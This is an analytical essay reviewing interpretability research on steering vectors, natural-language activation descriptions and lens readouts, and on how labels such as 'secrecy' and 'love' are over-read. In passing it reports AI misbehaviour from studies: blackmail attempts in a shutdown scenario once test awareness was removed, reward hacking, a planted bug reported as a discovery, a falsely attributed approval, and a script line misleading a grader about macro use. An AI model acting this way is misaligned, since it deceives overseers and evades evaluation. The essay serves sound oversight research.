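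The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the closing bracket of the tag around the formula, where the model represented the reward most clearly. They changed statements that even numbers are rewarded to say that even numbers are penalized. To reduce noise, they did this for five descriptions, averaged the five difference vectors and added the average only at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the vector hadn't simply broken the model.

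Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't by itself turn 42 into 43. The model has to process the edited information before it can affect the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that the description captures a belief about the situation that the model holds before it chooses.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading. The vector comes from the edited wording, so adding it may work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but not what kind of state it is. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and all three could respond to the vector in the same way. The weaker reading is easier to defend because the experiment doesn't distinguish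 a belief about the reward from a stored copy of the formula.

A simpler explanation would be that the vector only blurs the information about the reward, without conveying a penalty. This would also produce more odd answers, because the user asked for an odd number and the model always gives one when there is no formula. The random-vector control doesn't rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to interfere with the reward information in particular. One better control would be to delete the mention of a reward without adding a penalty. Another would be to add the vector when the user asks for an *even* number. If the model started giving odd numbers, the vector would have to be doing more than erasing the reward information.

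How often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the promised reward and even numerical details of how the model runs. The researchers report that the set-up doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, and suggest that such an artificial task may not produce robust behaviour. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check the result, though they could try similar edits on open models.

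### Editing a prediction of doubt

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, did something similar to this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Such models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" and then check a step. Vitenko trained an NLA for the model and found that the last paragraph of a description usually predicted what text would come next. Vitenko then replaced this paragraph with one of two fixed texts, one predicting that the solution would continue and the other that the model would stop to double-check.

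The test used 200 correct solutions. In each, Vitenko chose one paragraph break before an ordinary paragraph and one just before a "Wait", and added the difference vector there once, at α = 0.25. The table gives the share of continuations in which the next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt:

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
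| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits worked in the expected direction, and the random vector had little effect. The low strength was deliberate because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the effect no longer depended on what the edit meant. This happened in a much smaller model than Opus 4.6, but it is a reason to use several controls when an effect appears only at α = 0.5 or above, as with the mouse.

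The objection about promoting words applies here too, because the doubt text contained the sentence "Wait, let me double-check that." Vitenko also points out that the experiments didn't test whether the verbalizer's description was needed. Two generic texts written by hand, one about doubt and one about carrying on, might have produced an equally good vector. If so, the result would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful steering vectors, but it wouldn't be evidence that the descriptions were right.

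Other evidence suggests that an edit can work when the description is poor. This NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on ordinary web and chat text but only 0.30 on the model's mathematical reasoning, where Vitenko used it. In one published example, the description correctly indicated that the model had just found a contradiction, but it also included a quotation that appears nowhere in the solution. At most, a successful edit supports the part of the description that was edited.

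Vitenko then averaged the "continue" vectors from 35 paragraph breaks in a single solution and added the result at paragraph breaks throughout new problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by three to seven points in models of several sizes, possibly because some of the suppressed checks were needed. The doubt direction, averaged and applied in the same way, didn't add paragraphs of doubt, although the single edit had raised doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. An edit that works once at one token may therefore have a different effect when repeated.

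The measure of behaviour also needs care. Vitenko counted English expressions of doubt rather than the checks themselves. In one example, banning words that express doubt led the model to check its work in Chinese. A researcher who looked only for "Wait" would have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped checking.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

Researchers can test whether an edit changes what the model represents, and not only its output, by checking whether later steps use the new value correctly. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which they could check this exactly.

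In a simplified version with invented numbers, a model has a running total of 3, and the next instruction is "add 4". Researchers edit the activation so that it represents 5 instead of 3, and the model answers 9. It may have added 4 to the edited total, or the edit may just have pushed it towards the answer 9. To find out which, they keep the edit and change the instruction to "add 1". If the model now answers 6, it is using the edited total, but if it still answers 9, the edit was only pushing it towards that answer.

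In the real task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Shih and colleagues edited the activation to change one part of the state, which depended on the order of the moves, but left the written text alone. The model's next state followed from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the result usually changed to match. This is strong evidence that the model was computing with the edited value.

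They then tested whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which are averages of certain internal outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task correctly. The tasks were translating from English to Spanish with a Llama model and changing verbs from present to past tense with a Qwen model. For each task, they shuffled the examples in a prompt so that the words no longer matched, then tried to restore the right answers.

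Adding the function vectors at one layer achieved 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying the activations from a correct prompt into every remaining layer. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on correct and shuffled prompts, and they had little effect when scaled down to that length. Copying the correct prompt's activation at that one layer alone achieved less than 2% of the full effect. So the steering succeeded without recreating the state that the model normally uses.

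Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering was effective there, so the experiment doesn't show how often steering works. Llama responded specifically to the vector for its task, while Qwen responded to several other structured vectors of the same length.

The rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern, since a large added vector changed the ending and a replacement of normal size did not. This is good evidence that adding a vector towards mice can redirect the line, but weaker evidence that the model's own plan for "rabbit" works in the same way. The swap from spider to ant in the leg-counting prompt comes closer to the standard of the state-tracking task, because the answer "6" follows from the new concept but isn't the planted word. The Texas-to-California swap has the same advantage. The reward edit also had an indirect effect, but erasing the reward could have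 had the same effect.

### When a description mentions an influence

Auditors will often have a description that names a possible cause but no experiment that tests it. Suppose a user states an opinion, the model agrees, and the description mentions the user's opinion. The opinion may have changed the answer, or the model may have agreed without it. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* tests whether descriptions distinguish these cases, using two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

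Sood asked each question twice, once plainly and once with an influence. The influence could be a short biography of someone who prefers one option, a claim that most people in a survey chose it, or four other questions that all had the same answer letter. A case counted as "swayed" if the answer changed to the option the influence favoured. The questions came from international opinion surveys, and Sood left out those with a correct answer, because a model that changes its answer to one of those might be correcting a mistake. In a second dataset, users stated an opinion on one of 32 claims, many of them about research on language technology.

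The NLA described only the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The scores are AUROC values. For the last row of the table, this is the probability that the classifier ranks a random swayed case above a random unswayed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the classifier predicted | AUROC on the survey questions |
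|---|---|
| The model's answer | At least 0.98 |
| The option that the influence favoured | 0.81 and 0.92, where measurable |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The descriptions therefore contained much information about the influence and the answer but almost none about the link between them. The model's answer alone predicted whether the influence had changed it just as well as the descriptions did, with scores of 0.58 and 0.62 in Sood's two comparisons.

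The activations contained more information about the outcome than the descriptions did. A linear probe scored 0.86 on the cases with a claimed survey majority, where the descriptions scored 0.58. The gap was much smaller for the biographies, at 0.68 against 0.60. Sood rightly notes that this is not a fair comparison of monitoring tools, because the probe was trained on this exact question and the NLA was not. The probe may also have detected something other than influence. A model that was undecided to begin with is easier to sway, so signs of indecision in the activation would help predict the outcome.

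The descriptions did much better on the 32 claims, scoring between 0.83 and 0.92. Sood suspects this dataset was easier, because many prompts shared wording and the models changed their answers in 47% of cases, compared with 6% to 23% on the survey questions. If so, the main finding depends on the survey questions.

To explain the gap, Sood added a sentence to each description saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. If the reconstructor could use this information, the true sentence should have improved the reconstruction more than the false one. The difference between them was not significant, and both led to worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence did. Sood concludes that training never rewards the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence worked, so no prompt should be able to recover that information.

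That conclusion is too strong. The experiment used the dataset of 32 claims, where the descriptions had predicted the outcome fairly well, so it can't fully explain a failure that appeared on the other dataset. Dingeto and Denamganaï also both found that reconstructors respond very weakly to single claims of any kind. Sood plans to test the explanation properly by adding a reward for this information to NLA training.

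Sood also tried grading descriptions automatically, by having a language model compare pairs of them and pick the one from a swayed case. To test this judge, Sood planted an unusual word in every swayed description and in none of the others. A judge that relied on the word would have been right every time, but this one was right in 43% of cases for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. Sood therefore used the word classifier, which counts words and pairs of words and so may miss a meaning that depends on a whole sentence. The study also left out the larger released NLAs, which didn't fit on the available hardware.

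The most useful part of the design for an auditor may be the plain version of each question, which leaves out the user's opinion. Running it tests directly whether the opinion was necessary for the answer, and doesn't require an NLA. This method works only when the suspected cause is in the prompt and can be deleted, so it can't be used for a plan that the model formed by itself.

### Good labels and poor steering

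SAE labels can likewise describe what a direction responds to without predicting how it affects the output. Arad and colleagues found that few directions both track a concept in the input and drive it in the output. For two years, researchers have used benchmarks to try to measure how well good labels predict good steering.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it, using concepts from the labels of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. SAEs did poorly on both tasks. Plain prompting was the best way to steer. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the average activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it. We can't infer from the SAEs' poor scores how detection and steering are related, because an SAE feature with the wrong label would fail at both.

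Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, looked at the relationship itself. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score measured how accurately a language model could use a feature's label to predict which new texts would activate the feature. For steering, they took the method from *AXBENCH*, in which a judge gives the steered output 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and being fluent (F):

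steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A low score on any one measure pulls this average down. An elephant feature that gets the full 2 marks for the concept but only 1 for each of the others scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a feature that makes the model ignore the question completely scores 0.

They then compared the SAEs in pairs to see whether the one with better labels also steered better. Kendall's τ_b, which ranges from −1 (never) to 1 (always), was 0.298. If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

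Many features hardly affect the output, which could have hidden a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering. The researchers therefore selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The correlation between steering scores and interpretability dropped to about 0.08, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

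These figures compare whole SAEs, not individual features. They show that choosing an SAE for its good labels is a poor way to get good steering, but not how likely a particular well-labelled feature is to steer badly. The drop to 0.08 is also hard to interpret because the researchers compared the steering of a few selected features with a label score for the whole SAE. Wang and colleagues still consider labels valuable for other purposes, such as filtering data.

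A developer's informal test on a version of Google's Gemma 4 suggests one way an accurate label can mislead. The developer had trained the model to adopt a personality given by numbers in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some SAE features tracked a trait's number closely, with correlations up to about 0.9, and appeared to control the model's personality, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on it.

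The developer then built another direction from the difference between anxious and calm prompts, and this one did change the personality of the replies. Of its 32 largest SAE components, 11 were among the features that responded to anxious language, and none were among those that tracked the number. The features that had seemed to control the trait were apparently responding to a number in the prompt. Labelling them "level of neuroticism" would have predicted their activity almost perfectly but misdescribed what they did.

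In a further check on 90 replies, however, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with how neurotic the replies were. Since the number had little effect on the replies, it is unsurprising that the features for reading it had none. A better test would use a trait that the number does control. The same developer also found considerable overlap between the features that detect harmful requests and those that make a model refuse, so the features for reading a concept are not always separate from those that drive behaviour.

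### Taking the concept away

Most of these experiments add something to an activation, so they are mainly evidence about sufficiency. The edit test bears on both sufficiency and necessity, because changing "rabbit" to "mouse" adds one concept and removes another. If the rabbit disappears from the output, we can't tell whether the model needed the old concept or the new one overrode it. A cleaner test of necessity would delete the rabbit from the description without replacing it, for example by changing "a rhyme about a rabbit" to "a rhyme". The researcher would then remove the resulting difference from the activation and check how often the line still ended with "rabbit".

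Vitenko's edit towards continuing comes close to this, since it replaces a prediction of doubt with a prediction of an ordinary next step. The model still expressed doubt 74.2% of the time. Either something other than this prediction could also produce the doubt, or the small vector removed only part of the prediction. A larger vector wouldn't show which, because large vectors suppressed doubt in this model regardless of which concept they represented.

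Removal works best when researchers know which part of the network uses the information. In one version of their state-tracking task, Shih and colleagues blocked a single connection that carried the edited value to where the model worked out the next state. This removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. In the other version, the model also needed the information but had several routes for using it. No single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking four connections together removed about 69%.

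Whether a decoded concept is necessary also depends on which behaviour we test. With the Spanish passage, swapping the directions changed which author the model named but not the language it wrote in. An auditor who had tested only the language would have concluded that the decoded word had no effect.

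## How short labels such as "secrecy" and "love" are over-read

The label "secrecy" can pass every test so far (it comes from the activation, it is accurate, and removing the concept changes the output) whether the model is keeping a secret, refusing to keep one or summarising a spy novel. A one-word label has no subject, verb or object, so readers have to supply them, and they can easily assume that the subject is the model.

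### One word, several meanings

The word "fake" shows how much depends on the missing parts. The Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens that an activation tends to make a model produce, gave this word in several of the auditing cases in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

| What the Claude model was doing | Some of the decoded words | What was fake |
|---|---|---|
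| Reading a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive | "fake", "fictional" | The scenario |
| Reading search results that an auditor had made up | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | Text from someone else |
| Adding a bug to a codebase so that it could report finding one | "fake", "panic" | The model's own discovery |
| Passing off a subagent's approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud" | The approval |

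The model had recognised someone else's deception in the second case and was preparing its own in the third. The researchers needed the transcripts to fill in the last column.

A decoded word may also be present because the model needs to avoid it. The same researchers wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Then they removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers among those where the lens gives readable results. The model could still name France almost as well as before, but across 63 such items, it became about five times as likely to give the implied answer when asked for a different one. Removing the direction for another item of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model had apparently been using its representation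 of France to avoid saying "France". If secrecy works the same way, a model could represent it while making sure that it hides nothing.

The attitude may also belong to a character. When the researchers told Claude to play a cynic, a demon or one of 38 other roles, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the token that opens its turn, but not when Claude was playing its usual self. A reader who sees words like these next to "secrecy" can infer that the secrecy may belong to a spy the model is playing, but a report that quotes only "secrecy" leaves them out.

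Even "elephants" can be less specific than it looks. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. If the words had nothing in common, only about six of the words the model had already read were among the top 25 tokens at any layer. If the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was among the top 25 after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category, which the lens can show only through its members. A reading of "elephant" after "lion, giraffe, zebra" might therefore mean no more than "animals".

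### Reading phrases instead of single tokens

Some of this loss comes from the Jacobian lens itself. It has one direction for each token, so it may give "black" whether the model represents a black hole or black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't fix this, because the sum is the same for "hole black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how the three are related.

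Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, present a method for reading whole phrases, which they call Concept Lens. It works in two stages:

1. It takes tokens from an existing lens's ranking as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in view.
2. It puts each phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over the sentence about Paris, minus what they have in common for all phrases, give a direction for the phrase. The method then ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well their directions match the activation.

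The researchers tested the method on five open models with 2,400 prompts, each of which required an unstated concept of several tokens. In one prompt, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first work out "black hole". The method ranked the right phrase in its top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a related tool called the R-lens. An earlier method that needs a prepared list of concepts did so for 21.7%.

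Most failures happened in the first stage, which generates the candidate phrases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. So if "plan to conceal" is missing from such a readout, the first stage may never have generated it. That stage also uses the prompt, so a phrase can come from the text. The activation only determines how the phrase ranks against the alternatives.

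Labels that are phrases can distinguish cases in which the model gives the same output. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in a pair, although the statements in one of them contradicted each other. Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another test, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when someone used an expression sarcastically than when they meant it. That would help in interpreting "love" when it is decoded from "I'd love to work this weekend". Neither result shows what the model did with the information, and in the contradictory puzzle it seems to have made no difference to the answer.

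One experiment suggests that word lists are enough for some transcripts but not others. An AI investigator assessed 18 claims about six Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts, using either Jacobian lens words or NLA descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the investigator did about as well with the words as with the descriptions on four of the six. On a transcript in which a formula rewarded even numbers, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the words and 10 with the descriptions. It found words such as "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" but couldn't establish from them that the model suspected a test. The comparison favours the NLA, since the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA paper.

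A full description can state who is hiding what from whom, but such details are wrong more often than themes are. A reader who follows the rule to trust the themes will therefore keep "secrecy" and discard the details that would have explained it.

### How often a hit would mean concealment

How much a reading of "secrecy" should worry an auditor also depends on how common concealment is. Take 100,000 invented transcripts, 1% of which involve concealment by the model. A tool decodes "secrecy" in 60% of those and in 2% of the rest:

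| | Transcripts | "Secrecy" decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 1,000 | 600 |
| No concealment | 99,000 | 1,980 |

There are 2,580 hits, and 600 of them involve concealment, which is about 23%. In general,

P(concealment given a hit) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

The hit raises the probability of concealment from 1% to 23%, so more than three quarters of flagged transcripts involve no concealment, even though the tool is thirty times as likely to flag a transcript when concealment is present. If 10% of transcripts involved concealment, the same hit would raise the probability to 77%. A tool that seems reliable on a collection of suspicious transcripts can therefore produce mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic.

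If a second tool with the same error rates also gave a hit, the 23% would rise to about 90%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. They may not be. For example, a spy novel could trigger an SAE feature for secrecy and an NLA description of secrecy for the same reason, and then the second hit would add little.

The absence of a hit needs the same care, since 400 of the 1,000 concealing transcripts in the example produce none. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat a description as testimony and the lack of one as proof of innocence. The paper traces the idea that NLAs reveal true thoughts to Anthropic's announcement, which described turning Claude's thoughts into text, and to press coverage that went further. It considers the technical paper on NLAs more careful.

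So far, the 2% has been a rate per transcript. Suppose instead that 2% of descriptions mention secrecy for innocent reasons, and that an auditor decodes 50 tokens and flags the transcript if any of them does. With independent errors, the chance of flagging an innocent transcript is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Even if the auditor now caught every case of concealment, only about 1.6% of the flagged transcripts would contain any. The real figure would be somewhat higher because errors at nearby tokens tend to be correlated, but with a rule of this kind, false alarms always become more common as the auditor reads more tokens.

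Word lists offer even more chances to over-read, because the top 25 words at 50 tokens and 40 layers make 50,000 entries for a single transcript. Someone who searches them for anything sinister will probably find "secret", "trick" or "hidden" somewhere, and a reader who sees only the quoted word can't tell how many others the searcher passed over. The remedy is to choose the words, tokens and layers before looking, and to count the same words in comparable transcripts where nobody suspects concealment.

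### Evaluation awareness, the best-tested reading

Researchers have tested readings of unverbalized evaluation awareness much more thoroughly than readings of "secrecy" or "love". A model has this awareness when it represents, but does not say, that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and decoded them into descriptions with the NLA for Opus 4.6. A language model then graded each description, and they counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions passed. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that the grader interprets the descriptions much as the researchers do, but it doesn't show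 that the descriptions are accurate about the model.

The procedure was applied to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. On 10 of the 16, it classed more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of a test, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected one. Only on the blackmail test did the model write this in more than 5% of transcripts. For comparison, real conversations were decoded too, including some with harmful requests that resemble alignment tests, and the rates were low. In transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding assistant, the procedure flagged 2 of 50. Both were about designing evaluations, so the procedure identified the topic correctly, but the user was discussing tests for purposes other than testing the model.

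The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level. If one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the rate p for a single description follows from

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.04

which gives p ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%. The NLA therefore seldom mentions tests when there is no reason to. This calculation assumes that descriptions are independent, which is doubtful when both flagged transcripts are about evaluations. Two out of 50 is also a small count, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. A rate only slightly above 5% on some evaluation could still be noise.

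To test whether the measure follows the model's suspicion, the researchers tried to change that suspicion in two ways. First, they made a steering vector by taking the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched prompt. Adding this vector raised the share of aware transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. Second, they made the tests more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. Across eleven evaluations, the rewritten prompts never gave a higher rate of aware transcripts than the originals, though several of the differences were within noise.

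A simple score based on the Jacobian lens gave similar results. It compares the readings for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, steering moved this score in the expected direction on all six evaluations, and the realistic prompts lowered it on all eleven, clearly on eight. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 points where the model began a turn, and a flagged point had a higher lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. No language model writes the lens's words, so this agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is an artefact of the verbalizer. However, the lens separated tests from real use less cleanly than the NLA method did, and six of the 16 evaluations didn't score above ordinary conversations with Claude.

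### A belief about being tested, or an artificial-looking prompt?

Šekrst and Geld object that these readings needn't reflect a belief, because a state that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the experiments in the same way.

Some of the descriptions that counted as aware strengthen this objection. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" and "Consistent with swebench task format" name well-known benchmarks, but recognising the style of a benchmark question doesn't imply believing that one is being tested. The lens score has the same weakness, because "fictional" and "simulation" also fit a prompt that merely looks artificial.

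Steering is a partial exception, since the vector came from a statement about testing rather than from a difference in format. But steering may only have added the topic of testing to the activations, and the verbalizer could then output that topic like any other inserted concept.

Removing the state and observing what the model does gives stronger evidence. In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Researchers removed the Jacobian lens directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Some of this drop is expected, because the removal also makes such words harder to produce. But attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13, and in the published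 example the model's reasoning treated the shutdown as real.

The result suggests that the model represented the situation as unreal and that this affected its choice in some runs, because a record of only the prompt's format wouldn't be expected to restrain a model from blackmail. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, so general disruption from the alteration may explain part of the change. The 28 tokens mix words for tests with words for fiction, so the experiment can't show whether the model thought it was in a test or in a story.

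A more direct way to answer the objection would be to vary format and purpose separately. Real users sometimes paste exam questions into a chat, and their prompts look like a benchmark without being a test of the model. If descriptions mention evaluation as often for those prompts as for the benchmark itself, the mentions depend on the format.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard their measure as useful for comparisons but not as an estimate of how strongly a model believes anything. If 20% of transcripts count as aware, that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The percentage depends on how many tokens are checked, and 50 was an arbitrary choice. For example, if each token's description had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged (an invented rate), checking 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts and checking 200 would flag 63%, with no change in the model.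 The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate of written suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long often missed the short passage where the model voiced suspicion.

### What readings of "secrecy" have shown

Nobody has run a comparable set of tests on "secrecy", and the published cases support different conclusions. In a rigged-tool case like the one described earlier, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, so the word can't concern a result the model was about to leave out. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared just after the wrong result and may well concern what the model was about to leave out.

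A better-known example reached the press in a misleading form. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* quotes Anthropic as reporting that "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appear at the start of ordinary coding responses in "a model secretly trained to sabotage code". The matching experiment in the research paper used a model that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built it in stages, so the researchers could compare four versions:

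| Version | Deception words at the start of a coding reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | Essentially none |
| After training on invented documents about reward hacks | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to hack | More |
| After later safety training | Fewer, but still present |

The researchers used 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit-card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I", read the lens there, and counted words from a fixed list that included "fake", "trick" and "secretly". Using a fixed list avoids picking out striking words after the fact, and the ordinary version is a control. The words did not appear on requests unrelated to coding.

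The paper describes the result as a representation of deceptive intent. The second row of the table is a reason for caution, because the words appeared before reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for hacking. They may reflect what the model had learned from the documents about how AI systems behave on coding tasks, rather than a plan to spoil the credit-card function. Checking whether replies with more of these words contain worse code would help settle this.

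The model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models gives a similar result. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its replies even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never showed them for the comparison model. None of the implanted biases relates to this question. Such words could therefore be very useful for finding a model with unusual training, but they are poor evidence that a particular answer is dishonest.

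The macro case from Claude Mythos Preview is more specific. The NLA's text described the "No_macro_used" variable as a way to mislead a grader, so it indicated who was hiding something, from whom and how. The script itself also shows that the model did use a macro.

The script alone can't confirm the variable's purpose. The variable is at the top, so the model might have written it while intending to comply and then used a macro anyway. That explanation would be much less likely if earlier drafts already contained a macro. Running the model many times from that line would show how often a macro follows, and telling it that nobody would grade the script would show whether the false line depends on expecting a grader. This is only one transcript, which researchers chose because it was striking, but it is still a better reason to investigate than the word "secrecy" would be.

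An independent researcher's informal study shows how easily a feature that seems to represent concealment can turn out to represent something else. The researcher used an open Llama 3.3 70B model with a similar hidden aim and 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that concealed the aim and one that confessed it. An SAE converted the average activation over each reply into 65,536 features. According to the write-up, 43 features differed between the two kinds of reply after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. One of the five features given as examples doesn't meet the stated threshold, so the count may need checking.

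The features looked less sinister once the researcher examined the texts that activated them. One responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and another to compliments such as "That's an excellent question". These are common ways to dodge a question, so the label "concealment" would fit the dataset well, but it would also flag many polite replies that conceal nothing.

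One feature distinguished the replies in the trained model but not in ordinary Llama, so training may have added it. Another showed a larger difference in ordinary Llama than in the trained model, so it can't be a sign of the hidden aim. Both models were reading replies from the dataset, so the activations show how a model processes concealing text, which may differ from how it represents its own decision to conceal.

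### What a reading of "love" could mean

A reading of "love" could support three claims: that the model represents the emotion, that the representation affects the model's behaviour, and that the model feels something. There is good evidence for the first claim and some for the second.

Sofroniew and colleagues use emotion vectors to make a strong case that models represent emotions. But they found that the same direction encodes an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the Assistant. So a high "loving" reading alone doesn't show who loves whom, just as the label "fake" doesn't show what is fake.

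The position of a reading doesn't settle this either, because a word such as "sympathy" decoded from the user's message may belong to the answer the Assistant is about to give. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a finished Claude model with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Both models wrote similar condolences, but in the finished model, words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" were already near the top of the lens's list while it was processing the user's message. In the base model, they mostly appeared later, during the reply.

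For the second claim, emotion readings taken before a reply correlate strongly with the reply's tone, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the vector sets the tone. An intervention gives more direct evidence, although it wasn't specific to love. The researchers removed the part of each activation that a few of the lens's directions could express, then asked the model about its own experience. Its answers contained much less language about experience than after other changes of the same size. The removal also reduced such language in short stories about other people, though the stories stayed coherent and were only slightly less well written. So these directions help the model write about inner life, whether its own or a character's.

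Researchers could test the label "love" by reducing the "loving" vector while the model advises someone who has just lost their job. If only the endearments disappeared, the vector would be controlling tone. If the model also started or stopped encouraging a bad plan, the vector would be affecting the advice too.

People read the most into words that sound like feelings. When researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, the lens showed "bridge" and also "damn". Across 40 such topics, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model, and it never appeared when the instruction was to think about the topic. Reading "damn" as annoyance at having failed goes further than the researchers do. They tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure, but acknowledge that the word might come from the instruction itself. The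 forbidden topic appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

None of these experiments gives direct evidence about whether a model feels anything. The paper on the Jacobian lens studies whether information is available for report and reasoning, a property some philosophers call access consciousness, and takes no position on subjective experience. Axios notes that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, but that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything.

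False alarms explain why a "loving" reading is weak evidence that a model feels love. In the invented example, "secrecy" was informative because it was thirty times as likely with concealment as without it. But a model needs some representation of love to predict love letters, novels and messages from the bereaved, whether or not it feels any. If a "loving" reading is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes the probability that the model feels love.
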